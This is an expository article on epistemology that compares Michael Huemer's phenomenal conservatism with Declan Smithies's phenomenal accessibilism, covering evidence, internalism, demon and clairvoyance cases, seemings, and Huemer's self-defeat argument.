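# Phenomenal conservatism and phenomenal accessibilism: two internalist theories of epistemic justification

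## Justification, evidence and internalism

In epistemology, the study of knowledge and rational belief, phenomenal conservatism and phenomenal accessibilism are rival theories of what gives a person good reason to believe something. Michael Huemer developed phenomenal conservatism, according to which you have justification to believe what seems true to you unless you have grounds for doubt. Declan Smithies developed phenomenal accessibilism, according to which you have justification to believe what is probable given the facts about your conscious mind. Both philosophers are internalists, which means roughly that they think what you have reason to believe depends on what is in your mind, not on whether your eyes and memory in fact lead you to the truth. They agree about much of ordinary perception but disagree about introspection, memory, logic, and what to do with doubts about your own reasoning.

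### Reasons to believe that there is a cup

Suppose you look at your desk and believe that there is a cup on it. Epistemologists want to know whether you have good reason to believe this, in the sense of "reason" that bears on truth. They call having such reason epistemic justification. In *Internalism Defended*, Feldman and Conee (2001) describe it as the kind of justification that a belief needs enough of to count as knowledge. A justified belief can still be false, as yours would be if what you saw were a convincing hologram.

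Epistemic justification is also distinct from usefulness. In *Evidentialism*, Feldman and Conee (1985) discuss John Heil's example of Sally, who has fairly good evidence that her husband is seeing another woman. Believing it would end her marriage, and she would be better off staying married. The belief would therefore be imprudent, but her evidence still supports it. Justification does not depend on choice either. You cannot help believing that the lights are on when you see them, but your belief is no less justified.

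A person can have good reason for a belief but hold it for a bad reason. Huemer's example, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Conservatism*, is a person who has powerful scientific evidence for the theory of evolution but believes it entirely on the word of a tarot card reader. This person has *propositional* justification, which is good reason to believe the theory, but lacks *doxastic* justification, which requires believing it for that reason. If you stare at the cup while thinking about lunch and form no belief about the cup, you have only propositional justification. Most of the dispute between Huemer and Smithies concerns propositional justification.

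Justification can also be lost. Philosophers call whatever removes it a *defeater*, and call justification that holds unless defeated *prima facie* or *defeasible*. If you reach for the cup and your hand closes on air, you have evidence that there is no cup, which is a rebutting defeater. If you instead learn that a colleague has been projecting images of cups onto desks, you have an undercutting defeater. It is not evidence against there being a cup, but it means that how the desk looks is no longer a good guide to whether there is one. Huemer gives the examples of a half-submerged stick that looks bent but feels straight (rebutting) and an object that looks red but turns out to be under red light (undercutting).

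If you see a cup on your desk and believe that the desk was bare last night, you might infer that somebody has been in your office. Your justification for this conclusion is *inferential*, meaning that it depends on your justification for believing other things. If you had no good reason to think that the desk was bare, the conclusion would lose its support. You did not infer that there is a cup on your desk, however, and many philosophers think that your justification for believing this is *foundational*, meaning that it does not depend on the justification of any other belief.

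The classic argument for foundational justification is a regress argument, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* traces back to Aristotle. Suppose all justification were inferential. Then your belief would need a justified premise, that premise would need another, and so on. Circular support seems to be no support, and nobody can complete an infinite chain of inferences. So if anyone is justified in believing anything, some beliefs must be justified without being inferred from others. Coherentists reply that beliefs support one another as a web, and infinitists deny that the endless chain is a problem. Huemer first proposed phenomenal conservatism as an account of foundational justification.

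### Evidence and evidential probability

The look of the desk is naturally called your *evidence* for the cup. Evidentialists hold that justification depends entirely on evidence. In Feldman and Conee's 1985 formulation, an attitude towards a proposition is justified for you at a time exactly when it fits the evidence you have at that time. The attitude may be belief, disbelief or suspension of judgement. When you look at a green lawn in daylight, believing that there is something green in front of you fits your evidence. Given your experience of how sugar tastes, disbelieving that sugar is sour fits your evidence too. And since nothing you know favours an even number of ducks in the world over an odd one, you should suspend judgement about whether the number is even.

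As it stands, evidentialism is only a framework. Smithies points out in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism* that an evidentialist still has to say what evidence is, and what it is for evidence to support a proposition. Your evidence about the desk might be the fact that there is a cup on it, the fact that you see one, or merely the fact that you have an experience as of one. Whichever it is, the evidentialist must also explain why it supports the proposition that there is a cup there over the proposition that there is a hologram of one. Huemer and Smithies give different answers to both questions.

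One common way to measure support is by probability. The *evidential probability* of a proposition is its probability given your evidence. Suppose there are ten cups in the office kitchen, seven blue and three white, and you know that a colleague has picked one at random and put it in your drawer. On this evidence the probability that the cup in the drawer is blue is 7/10, or 0.7. You might feel 95 per cent sure that it is blue, perhaps because you are fond of blue. That is a fact about your confidence, and the evidential probability is still 0.7. Now suppose you learn that the cup came from the top shelf, where you know that four of the ten cups stand, only one of them blue. The new probability is

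P(blue | top shelf) = P(blue and top shelf) / P(top shelf) = (1/10) / (4/10) = 0.25.

The evidential probability of white has risen from 0.3 to 0.75, so the evidence now favours white. In the duck case, the probability of an even number stays at 0.5.

The calculation assumed that the cup came from the top shelf, because anything in your evidence has probability 1 given that evidence. If your evidence had been only that your colleague *said* so, the top shelf would have been merely likely, and the result would have been between 0.25 and 0.7. The calculation also assumed that each cup was equally likely to be picked, because the choice was random. When the evidence is a visual experience and the rival hypotheses are a cup and a hologram, it is much less clear where the starting probabilities come from, and that is a large part of the question about support.

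### Two kinds of internalism

Philosophers use "internalism" for two claims about justification, which Feldman and Conee distinguished in 2001. *Mentalism* is the view that justification depends only on your mental states, so two people who are exactly alike mentally are justified in believing the same things to the same extent. *Accessibilism* is the view that justification depends on what you have some special access to, typically by introspection or reflection. In *The Phenomenal Basis of Epistemic Justification*, Smithies uses a strong form of accessibilism, on which you are always in a position to know which propositions you have justification to believe, as well as what gives you that justification.

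Feldman and Conee suspect that people ran the two views together because they assumed that we have special access only to mental things. But either view could be true without the other. On one possible theory, your justification today depends partly on experiences that you had last Monday and have since forgotten. Justification would then depend only on your mental life, yet you couldn't tell by reflection what you are justified in believing. (Huemer once defended a view of memory with this feature.) A philosopher might also hold that when you really see a cup, you can tell by reflection alone that you are seeing one and not just seeming to. A fact outside your mind would then be accessible to you, and accessibilism could be true even if justification depended on more than what goes on inside your head.

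Feldman and Conee prefer to define internalism as mentalism. The word "internalism" is also used in a separate debate about whether the content of your thoughts depends partly on your surroundings. There it corresponds to mentalism, yet many of the arguments on both sides focus on people's access to their own thoughts. Gertler (2015), in *Internalism, Externalism, and Accessibilism*, argues that this focus is misplaced. Smithies, in *Perception and the External World*, defends what he calls a moderate externalism about perception, but adds in a footnote that it counts as internalism by both of these definitions.

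Externalists hold that justification can depend on factors outside the mind. The best-known externalist theory is *reliabilism*, which Alvin Goldman introduced in 1979. In its simplest version, a belief is justified if it was produced by a reliable process, meaning one that produces mostly true beliefs. Perception, memory and good reasoning count as reliable, while wishful thinking and guesswork do not. On this account, your belief about the cup is justified because eyesight is a reliable way of finding out about cups. The most influential objections to this account come from three imaginary cases.

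### The brain in a vat

Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* presents a version of the problem with two psychological duplicates, Norma and Vicki. Norma is walking around a park and forming true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is a body floating in a vat of nutrients while a computer feeds her sensory systems. Everything looks the same to Vicki as it does to Norma, but almost all of Vicki's beliefs about her surroundings are false. Internalists judge that she is still as justified in her beliefs as Norma is. Since her way of forming beliefs is wholly unreliable, they conclude that justification does not require reliability. Graham credits the problem to Stewart Cohen, who first published it with Keith Lehrer in 1983. Descartes used a deceiving demon to ask whether we know anything about the external world, whereas Cohen's "new" demon problem is about whether the victim's beliefs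 are justified.

A variant from Feldman and Conee keeps the deception the same and changes only the subject's mental state. Hilary, a brain recently moved to a vat, believes because of an artificial memory that he ate oatmeal for breakfast yesterday. His belief is well justified if the memory is vivid and the meal typical for him, but poorly justified if the memory strikes him as faint and incongruous. The belief is false and its source abnormal in both cases, so the difference in justification seems to come from something internal.

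Some reliabilists deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified. Graham calls this the "heroic" response, after Ernest Sosa, and notes that its defenders usually grant that she is *rational*. Calling her blameless is not enough because, as Robert Audi stressed, her beliefs are epistemically better than those of someone brainwashed into the same opinions, who may be equally blameless. Calling her rational meets that objection, but it also makes the dispute look partly verbal, since Huemer and Smithies use "rational" and "justified" more or less interchangeably. The remaining disagreement is about which status matters when we ask what someone ought to believe, and Vicki's case alone does not settle it.

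Other reliabilists agree with internalists that Vicki's beliefs are justified, and look for a sense in which they come from a reliable process. Goldman suggested in 1986 that the process must be reliable in "normal" worlds, those that fit our general beliefs about the actual one. He gave this up two years later, partly because of an example from Cohen. In a world with clairvoyance waves, creatures might detect their surroundings by clairvoyance as well as we do by light. Their beliefs would surely be justified, although clairvoyance is not reliable in worlds like ours. On Sosa's view, to call beliefs justified is to say that the methods behind them are reliable in the speaker's own world. Vicki's methods are reliable in ours, so we can truly call her beliefs justified. Graham objects that the clairvoyant creatures would then speak truly when they call their own beliefs justified, while we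 would speak falsely if we said the same of them.

Goldman also tried distinguishing strong justification, which requires reliability, from weak justification, which Vicki can have without it. Laurence BonJour replied that we judge her to be *at least as* justified as we are, which a lesser grade of justification does not explain. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* describes the exchange.

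An evidentialist can also be an externalist. Timothy Williamson identifies a person's evidence with what she knows, so on his view Vicki has less evidence than Norma because she knows less. In *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence*, Kelly (2025) treats the deceived duplicate as a challenge to such accounts.

### The clairvoyant

In BonJour's converse example from 1980, Norman has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence for or against the existence of such powers or his having one. One day the power gives him the true belief that the President is in New York City, with no accompanying image or feeling. BonJour judges that Norman's belief is not justified. If he is right, reliability is not enough for justification.

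It matters that Norman has no inner sign. If clairvoyance gave him something like a view of the President, he would have an alien kind of perceptual experience, and Smithies agrees with Huemer that it would provide defeasible justification.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) collects several replies. Goldman proposed that people keep mental lists of processes they consider reliable or unreliable, and judge particular beliefs by those lists. Clairvoyance resembles things on most people's unreliable list, so they call Norman unjustified even when told that his power works. They call Vicki justified because vision is on the reliable list. This explains both verdicts neatly, but it is primarily a theory of how people apply the word "justified". Showing whether Norman *is* justified requires a further claim, such as that the truth of the verdict depends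 on the speaker's list.

Jack Lyons instead adds the condition that a justified belief not based on inference must come from a "primal" system, one that is closed to introspection and developed through learning and innate constraints. He thinks Norman's belief seems unjustified because readers picture Norman's power as a recent accident, the result of radioactive waste or a surgical prank. Goldman had also briefly suggested that Norman has prima facie justification that is defeated, but it is hard to see what would defeat it, since BonJour stipulates that Norman has no evidence against his power.

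### Super-blindsight

The third case starts from blindsight, a real condition in which damage to the primary visual cortex leaves patients with large blind areas in their visual field. Many report no experience of what appears there. Yet when experimenters make them guess whether a stimulus is an X or an O, they are often right, and are surprised to hear it. Smithies, in *Blindsight and Super-Blindsight*, notes that patients can learn about their record and then infer that their next guess is probably correct. He asks whether the unconscious information justifies a belief *without* that inference.

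Since actual patients do not form beliefs in this way, philosophers turn to a hypothetical super-blindsighter, whom Ned Block described in 1997. In Smithies's version, Susan forms beliefs about the blind area spontaneously and reliably, just as you form beliefs about the cup, but she has no visual experience of the area and no evidence that she has the ability. Smithies judges that her beliefs are no better justified than Norman's. Her case adds something to Norman's because the information she uses is already represented in her visual system and plays much the same role in guiding belief as it does in ordinary sight. If she still lacks justification, the reason seems to be that she lacks experience. Mentalism alone does not imply that she lacks justification, because a mentalist could count unconscious visual representations among the mental states that justify.

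A simple reliabilist will say that Susan is justified. Lyons's condition may not avoid this conclusion if the pathways she relies on developed in the ordinary way before her injury. Eric Thomson, commenting on Smithies's post, accepted the conclusion for blindsight. He said that *we* can know from the causal facts that such beliefs are justified, even if the person who has them cannot. Smithies replied that real patients withhold belief about the blind area and that nobody thinks them unreasonable. If they had evidence and ignored it, they would be like a juror who refuses to accept a well-supported verdict. This is some evidence about ordinary blindsight, but it bears less directly on Susan, who does form the beliefs. The argument about her depends more on a judgement about an imaginary person, which not all internalists share. Huemer wrote in 2001 that visual awareness without any felt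 quality would play the same sort of role in our knowledge of the world as ordinary perceptual experience.

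## What the two theories say

If Susan lacks justification because she has no visual experience of the blind area, a theory of justification should explain how visual experience justifies the beliefs of people who do have it. Huemer and Smithies start from the same explanation. When you look at your desk, it seems to you that there is a cup on it, and this gives you some reason to believe that there is. They disagree about how much other justification works this way.

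### Huemer's principle and its three strengths

Huemer introduced phenomenal conservatism in a 2001 book, *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*. In the original wording, if it seems to a person as if p (where p is any proposition), that person "thereby has at least prima facie justification for believing that p". Huemer revised the principle in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism* (2007): if it seems to you that p and you have no defeaters, you thereby have "at least some degree of justification" for believing it.

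Huemer explains the revision in a note to *Phenomenal Conservatism and the Internalist Intuition* (2006), which already uses the new wording. A weak and wavering appearance, such as a shape glimpsed at dusk, may give you some justification, but not enough for belief. The revision also extends the principle from foundational justification to justification in general. He thanks the philosopher Michael Tooley, who accepts neither version, for pointing out the need for changes.

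The word "thereby" in both versions means that the seeming itself gives you the justification, so you don't first need evidence that your eyes are reliable. The seeming gives you a reason to believe that there is a cup, and not merely that you are having a cup-like experience.

The principle leaves open whether anything besides seemings can justify a belief. Smithies therefore distinguishes three claims in *On the Global Ambitions of Phenomenal Conservatism*:

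- *Weak phenomenal conservatism*: seemings are sufficient for some justification. If it seems to you that p, you thereby have some defeasible justification to believe p.
- *Strong phenomenal conservatism*: seemings are also necessary. If you have any defeasible justification to believe p, that is because it seems to you that p.
- *Global phenomenal conservatism*: seemings ground all justification. You have enough justification to believe p exactly when p seems true to you, on balance and with enough strength, and you have it for that reason.

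The phrase "on balance" covers cases where seemings conflict. If you seem to see a cup but your hand seems to pass through it, then under the global principle you should go by the stronger seeming.

Huemer's two wordings state only the weak claim. But in the 2001 book he adds that this is the only principle of foundational justification, and that only seemings can defeat the justification other seemings provide. In 2016 he extended the account to inference, holding that you are justified in drawing a conclusion when the premises seem true, the conclusion seems to follow from them, and the conclusion seems true as a result.

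Smithies combines these claims into the global principle, which is his reconstruction and not Huemer's own wording. He cites Huemer's 2006 article for the claim that justification *supervenes* on seemings, meaning that two people cannot differ in what they have justification to believe unless they also differ in how things seem to them. The global principle adds a *grounding* claim, that people have justification *because* of how things seem to them. Smithies says he cannot find Huemer stating this explicitly, though he thinks it fits the spirit of Huemer's view. Supervenience alone doesn't imply grounding. For example, two squares cannot differ in perimeter without differing in area, but a square's area doesn't explain its perimeter, since the length of its sides explains both.

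Huemer has since come closer to the global principle. *Evidence Is Seemings*, an essay based on Huemer's side of a debate published in 2024, holds that all justification for belief derives from appearances and that nothing else affects it. But the essay also holds that you need evidence only to acquire a belief, and that to be justified in keeping it you need just a normally working memory and no defeaters. A normally working memory is not a seeming. The 2006 article also allows a belief to lose its justification because it fails to cohere with your other beliefs and appearances, even if you think it coheres. An objection to the global principle therefore need not apply to every view Huemer has defended.

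Other phenomenal conservatives make weaker claims. McAllister's *Seemings and the Foundations of Justification* argues that only seemings can justify a belief *immediately*. This restricts the strong principle to foundational justification.

### What a seeming is

Following Huemer, Smithies attributes three features to seemings. They have *phenomenal character*, meaning there is something it is like to have one. They have *content*, meaning they represent the world as being a certain way, and can misrepresent it. They also have *forcefulness*, which Smithies and others call *presentational force*. If you look at a cup on your desk, then close your eyes and picture it vividly, both experiences represent a cup on the desk, but only the first presents it as really there. Judging that there is another cup in the next room doesn't present that cup to you in this way either, even if you are quite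 sure of your judgement.

Presentational force is hard to define. Huemer sometimes explains it by saying that, in a perceptual experience, it seems to you that something matching the content exists here and now. Smithies objects that you could also imagine or judge that such a thing exists here and now, without any presentational force. He concludes that the force must belong to the *way* an experience represents things, and that we can convey it only by examples and contrasts like the one above.

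In everyday English, "it seems to me" often reports a tentative belief. Tucker, in *Seemings and Justification*, gives the example of someone saying that a certain economic policy seems best. Phenomenal conservatives use "seeming" for a state that can persist even when you don't believe what it presents. A stick half in water still looks bent after you have felt that it is straight. Huemer gives an example from set theory, the principle that for any condition there is a set containing exactly the things that meet it. This seems obvious, and it still appears correct after you learn that it must be false. It must be false because the set of all things that aren't members of themselves would belong to itself if and only if it didn't.

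Perhaps, then, a seeming is an *inclination* to believe, which you can resist. Ernest Sosa and Richard Swinburne have defended versions of this view, and Huemer gives three arguments against it in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*. First, you might be convinced, even in advance, that an experience would be illusory, and so never feel inclined to believe what it presented. Second, if Huemer is inclined to believe that a white cat is on the couch, that is because things look that way to him, and the appearance couldn't explain the inclination if the two were the same thing. Third, people can be inclined to believe something because they want it to be true, for instance that they will go to heaven, even though it doesn't seem true to them.

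The wishful thinking example shows that not every inclination to believe is a seeming. Sosa or Swinburne could reply that seemings are inclinations of a particular kind. This reply works less well against the argument about explanation, because an inclination of a particular kind doesn't explain itself either.

Earl Conee and Tooley suggest a less direct analysis. Perhaps the stick seems bent to you when you believe, or are inclined to believe, that some mental state of yours is evidence that it is bent. The stick could then still seem bent after you had lost all inclination to believe that it is, because you might still be inclined to treat its look as evidence. This analysis would be a problem for phenomenal conservatism, since taking yourself to have evidence doesn't by itself give you any. Huemer replies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy with a second case of wishful thinking.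 Jon wants there to be evidence of life after death, and for that reason alone is disposed to believe that he has some. It doesn't follow that it seems to Jon that there is life after death.

Most phenomenal conservatives conclude that a seeming is a distinctive kind of experience. Tucker agrees but admits that this may sound obscure. If critics ask what is distinctive about the experience, defenders of the view offer examples, or metaphors such as "recommending" a proposition as true. A critic might introspect and find only beliefs and inclinations to believe.

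Philosophers who accept the experience view still disagree about how seemings relate to sensory images. Tucker imagines that you and he are both looking at his wife, whom you have never met. Your visual images might be exactly alike, but it seems only to him that she is his wife. He infers that the seeming is distinct from the image. Huemer's 2001 book treats sensory experiences as seemings, but according to the review of *Seemings and Justification* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his 2013 chapter is among those that deny that a visual seeming is just a visual experience with the same content. Smithies still calls perceptual experiences seemings, and the cup example below does not depend on who is right.

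### Whether there are seemings outside perception

Huemer thinks there are many kinds of seemings. His examples in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy include seeing a squirrel outside the window, seeming to remember eating a tomatillo cake, finding it intuitively true that no completely blue object is simultaneously red, and being introspectively aware of a slight thirst. Michael DePaul objected that these states are extremely different and have nothing interesting in common. Huemer replies that someone who believes that x + y = y + x because it is intuitively obvious and someone who believes that the cat is on the couch because she seems to see it there both believe something because it seems to be the case. Sally, by contrast, believes that her son was wrongly convicted because she cannot bear the alternative.

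Smithies accepts that there are intuitive, introspective and inferential experiences, and that they may be *assertive* like perception, meaning that they represent something as true. But he denies that they have presentational force, which he thinks only perceptual experience and perceptual memory have. Being assertive isn't enough to justify belief in the way that seeing does, since judgements are assertive too and everyone in this debate agrees that they can't justify belief in that way. Recalling last night's bare desk as it looked to you then is a seeming. Huemer would also count remembering that Canberra is the capital of Australia, with no accompanying scene, as a seeming, but Smithies would not.

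They would probably also disagree with Tucker about blindsight. Tucker suggests that patients have weak seemings about the blind area, which feel like an assurance that something is so and explain why they guess well. Smithies replies that these may be mere hunches, which involve a feeling of assurance but don't present anything to the patient.

This dispute is difficult to settle. The word "seems" doesn't help, because people also use it for judgements. Smithies thinks that introspection can't settle it either, since both sides can agree on how intuition feels like perception and how it doesn't, and still disagree about whether the likeness is close enough for intuition to justify belief. He argues instead from weak phenomenal conservatism, which he accepts, and which implies that an intuition with presentational force would give some justification for its content, however absurd. He finds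 the resulting verdicts about logic, introspection and one's own rationality implausible, and infers that there are no such intuitions. The argument is unusual because it draws a conclusion about what intuitions are like from premises about what they justify. It also depends on the judgement that the verdicts are implausible, and Huemer accepts some of them.

Phenomenal conservatives need some limit on what counts as a seeming. In teaching notes on Huemer's book, *Michael Huemer, Skepticism and the Veil of Perception*, Tooley complains that Huemer offers no analysis of "seems". It seems to many people that there are electrons. If this is a seeming in the relevant sense, they have foundational justification for believing in electrons, independent of any experiments. A phenomenal conservative could answer that "seems" here reports only a belief. But phenomenal conservatives would then need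 a way to tell an intuition from a confident judgement, and Smithies doubts that the two differ in the right way.

### The parts of phenomenal accessibilism

Smithies's theory is a form of evidentialism that measures support by evidential probability. *The epistemic role of consciousness* (Smithies 2023), which summarizes his 2019 book of the same name, explains that the theory combines a view about what evidence is with a requirement on what evidence supports. A theory of introspection connects the two.

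The view about evidence, called the *phenomenal conception of evidence*, is that your evidence at any time consists of all and only the phenomenally individuated facts about your current mental states. A fact about an experience is phenomenally individuated because what the experience is like makes it the experience it is. Beliefs need a different treatment, since you can believe that your desk was bare last night while thinking about lunch. Smithies therefore identifies beliefs with dispositions to make conscious judgements. Malmgren, in *Beliefs as Dispositions to Make Judgments*, calls them "one-track" dispositions because they dispose you only to make conscious judgements. Your belief about the desk is part of your evidence because you would consciously judge that the desk was bare if the question came up.

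On this conception, your evidence does not include the cup, the reliability of your eyes, or the unconscious processing of edges in your visual system. It also excludes last Monday's experiences, unless you have a present memory of them. But it includes more than seemings. If you imagine a cup, the fact that you are imagining one is part of your evidence. That fact supports the proposition that you are imagining a cup, though not that there is one.

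Smithies distinguishes two senses of "evidence", which Byrne (2021) discusses in *Smithies's Mentalism and E=K*. When you see a cup, the fact that you have the experience gives you justification to believe that there is a cup. Smithies calls this fact *justification-making* evidence. The proposition that there is a cup, which you may now use as a premise in further reasoning, is *justification-showing* evidence. Smithies normally uses "evidence" in the justification-making sense, but Byrne doubts that the word has this sense at all. Suppose Declan is justified in believing that there is a cat before him because he is in a certain brain state, one that people are normally in only when there is a cat before them. If the fact that he is in this state were part of his evidence, it would have probability 1 on his evidence, so he would have justification to believe it. But he has no justification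 to believe this about his brain.

Byrne's example shows that something doesn't count as evidence just because it makes a belief justified. The example is less damaging when the justifying fact is that you are having an experience of a cat, since you can plausibly know that fact just by having the experience. Smithies develops this thought into the *simple theory of introspection*, on which being in a phenomenally individuated mental state gives you conclusive evidence that you are in it, namely the fact that you are. You don't need a further inner experience in which you seem to be in that state.

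The requirement on support is *accessibilism* in a probabilistic form:

If the evidential probability of p is n, then it is evidentially certain that the evidential probability of p is n.

A proposition is evidentially certain if its evidential probability is 1. If your evidence makes it 0.7 probable that the cup in your drawer is blue, then it is evidentially certain that this probability is 0.7. As a result, you have justification to believe something if and only if you have justification to believe that you have this justification.

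A philosopher can accept either the account of evidence or the account of support without the other. In his reply to a symposium on the book, Smithies notes that Richard Feldman accepts his view of evidence but rejects his version of accessibilism, Daniel Greco does the opposite, and Anna-Sara Malmgren rejects both.

### How accessibilism follows

Smithies derives accessibilism from the claims that evidence is self-evident and that facts about what evidence supports are self-evident. He calls a proposition "self-evident" if it has evidential probability 1 whenever it is true, so a self-evident proposition need not be obvious. The derivation goes as follows, with the steps of probability theory filled in.

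1. Suppose that the evidential probability of p is n. Then your total evidence e makes p probable to degree n, or P(p | e) = n.
2. Your evidence is self-evident, so it is evidentially certain that your total evidence is e.
3. Facts about evidential support are self-evident, so it is evidentially certain that P(p | e) = n.
4. If two propositions each have probability 1, they have probability 1 together, because the probability that at least one is false is at most 0 + 0. So it is evidentially certain that your total evidence is e *and* that e makes p probable to degree n.
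5. Together these entail that the evidential probability of p is n. A proposition is at least as probable as anything that entails it, so it is evidentially certain that the evidential probability of p is n.

The probability theory is uncontroversial, which leaves steps 2 and 3. Step 2 is easy to confuse with the trivial point that anything in your evidence has probability 1 given that evidence. Suppose your evidence includes a fact about the world outside your mind, such as the fact that there is a cup. Then it is certain on your evidence that there is a cup, but it may not be certain that this fact *is part of your evidence*, since you might only seem to see a cup.

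The derivation requires you to be certain which facts your evidence contains. You must also be certain that it contains no others, because an extra fact can change the probabilities, as learning about the top shelf did. Smithies says in his summary that it must always be certain which facts your evidence includes, and Byrne quotes him as holding that you can always know by introspection "whether or not" you are in a phenomenally individuated state. If that is right, you can be certain of the experiences you lack as well as those you have. This is why the simple theory matters so much to accessibilism, and why Smithies restricts evidence to facts about your conscious mind.

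For step 3, Smithies treats facts about evidential support like truths of logic. He calls both *epistemically necessary*, meaning that a priori grounds conclusively justify them. He adopts an interpretation of probability from David Chalmers, on which such truths hold at every point in the space of possibilities over which the probabilities are defined, so no evidence can give them a probability below 1. Smithies admits that he has no general formula for deciding which truths are epistemically necessary, though he thinks there are good reasons to include facts about support. Someone who thinks you can be rationally unsure how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis will reject the derivation at this step.

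### One cup and four propositions

Suppose that Ana looks at a desk, it clearly seems to her that there is a cup on it, and she has no defeaters. Assume that her evidence makes it 0.95 probable that there is a cup, a number that comes from neither theory. Huemer's principle doesn't mention probabilities, so assume also that the seeming is strong enough for belief. Ana is absorbed in looking at the cup and has no seemings about her own experience or about probabilities.

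*(a) There is a cup.* On both theories, Ana has justification to believe this. On global phenomenal conservatism, she has it because it seems to her strongly enough that there is a cup. On phenomenal accessibilism, she has it because 0.95 is high enough. Smithies doesn't set an exact threshold, but Byrne points out that it must be above 0.5, since otherwise you could have justification to believe both a proposition and its negation.

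*(b) It seems to Ana that there is a cup.* According to the simple theory, this is certain on Ana's evidence because it is true. The global principle gives her justification to believe (b) only if it also introspectively seems to her that it visually seems to her that there is a cup. She has no such introspective seeming, so the principle gives her no justification. Huemer may be able to avoid this result. *Evidence Is Seemings* suggests that conscious states may be identical with their own appearances, so that the appearance of being in pain just is the pain. If Ana's visual experience is likewise the appearance that she is having it, both theories give her justification for (b).

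*(c) A logical truth that does not strike Ana as true.* Consider the following proposition: if there are any cups in the kitchen, then there is one such that, if it is chipped, they all are. This is a logical truth, though it sounds false to many people. If every cup is chipped, any cup is an example. If some cup isn't chipped, that cup is an example, because standard logic counts a conditional as true when its first part is false. Before Ana thinks of this proof, the proposition doesn't seem true to her, so the global principle gives her no justification to believe it. On phenomenal accessibilism, its probability is 1 all along. Ana may be unable to believe it for a good reason until she finds a proof, but this affects only doxastic justification. Whether a theory should treat every logical truth this way is a question for the discussion of logic.

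*(d) Proposition (a) is 0.95 probable on Ana's evidence.* By the derivation, it is certain what Ana's evidence is and certain that this evidence makes (a) 0.95 probable, so (d) has probability 1. Ana should be less than certain that there is a cup, but she should be certain how probable it is on her evidence. On the global principle, she has justification for (d) only if it seems to her that the probability is 0.95, and she has no such seeming.

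| Proposition | Global phenomenal conservatism | Phenomenal accessibilism |
|---|---|---|
| (a) There is a cup | Justified, because it seems so | Justified, with probability 0.95 |
| (b) It seems to her that there is a cup | Not justified without an introspective seeming (unless the experience is its own appearance) | Justified, with probability 1 |
| (c) The logical truth about the cups | Not justified until it seems true | Justified, with probability 1 |
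| (d) Proposition (a) is 0.95 probable | Not justified unless it seems so | Justified, with probability 1 |

Phenomenal accessibilism is the stricter theory if Ana has misleading seemings, though the table might suggest that it is always more generous. Suppose it strongly seems to her that her evidence makes it only 0.5 probable that there is a cup. The global principle then gives her justification to believe this, unless another seeming defeats it. On phenomenal accessibilism she has no such justification, because it remains certain that the probability is 0.95.

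These differences would remain even if Smithies accepted that seemings are the only evidence. If a proposition's support still depended on its probability given those seemings, (c) would have probability 1 without seeming true. So would (b), since the seeming would itself be part of Ana's evidence. Smithies therefore regards the disagreement about support as more fundamental than the one about what evidence is. A phenomenal conservative who adopted his account of support would have to give up the strong and global principles.

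The weak principle would still hold, and Smithies accepts it. He treats it as part of the nature of evidential support. On his view, it is necessarily true and knowable a priori that things are probably the way they seem when you have no defeaters. He thinks beliefs also make their contents probable by default, though to a lesser degree. Huemer and Smithies therefore agree that Ana can reasonably believe there is a cup on the desk without independent evidence that her eyesight is good. Vicki, in her vat, could have the same justification for the same belief.

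## The general arguments for each theory

Huemer argues that if seemings did not justify belief, nobody could be justified in denying that they do. Smithies's main argument is about what evidence is and starts from the idea that you can always tell what you have justification to believe.

### The self-defeat argument

Huemer first gave his argument in 2001 and restated it in *Compassionate Phenomenal Conservatism*. In outline:

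1. Leaving aside faith, self-deception and the like, people's beliefs rest on how things seem to them.
2. A belief is justified only if it rests on something that is a source of justification for it.
3. So if seemings are not a source of justification, no belief is justified.
4. So if seemings are not a source of justification, nobody is justified in believing that they are not.

The first premise is an empirical claim about why people believe things. Huemer grants that a cat on the couch can cause you to believe that there is a cat there, but only by making it appear to you that there is one. If you had exactly the same experience without a cat, you would form the same belief. Sceptics who distrust their senses are no exception, because they rely on an argument whose premises seem true to them. Huemer allows that there could be creatures who formed beliefs without any appearances, or who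 believed the opposite of whatever seemed true, but he thinks we can tell on reflection that we are not like that.

Earl Conee objected that people often justifiably infer a conclusion that does not itself seem true. For example, when you add up a long column of figures, the total may not seem right or wrong to you. Huemer replies in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy that such a belief still ultimately rests on premises you accept because they seem true.

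The second premise draws on the distinction between propositional and doxastic justification. For example, if you believe in evolution because a tarot reader told you it is true, your belief is unjustified, no matter how good your evidence for evolution is. Huemer gives three ways of making this precise and does not choose between them.

The distinction matters because a rival theory may well imply that you have *propositional* justification to believe it. A reliabilist can say that there are reliable ways of arriving at reliabilism. Huemer's complaint is that reliabilists don't hold their view because of the reliability of anything. They hold it because it seems right to them, or because the arguments for it do, and they would still hold it if things seemed the same but their faculties were unreliable. (A reliabilist who counts seemings as a source of justification, because they are usually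 correct, escapes the argument by accepting what Huemer wants to prove.)

So far the argument leaves open the possibility that no belief is justified. BonJour wrote that if Huemer's defence of relying on perceptual experience is the best we can do, we are left with scepticism about beliefs based on it. Huemer answers that if no belief is justified, BonJour's reasoning can't justify a belief in scepticism either. To rule scepticism out, Huemer adds the premise that *something* is justified to some degree, which he regards as the least anyone could assume in any discussion.

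Huemer's self-defeat argument can show at most that a rival theory can't be both true and justifiably believed, which is less than its name suggests. Chappell (2010), in *Huemer's Self-Defeat Argument*, points out that if phenomenal conservatism is true, a philosopher is justified in believing a rival theory when it seems right to them and they have no defeaters. Beillard (2016), in *Phenomenal Conservatism, Reflection and Self-Defeat*, makes a similar point about believers in reliabilism. Chappell adds that showing a theory can't be both true and justifiably believed would be enough to refute it, provided that some beliefs are justified.

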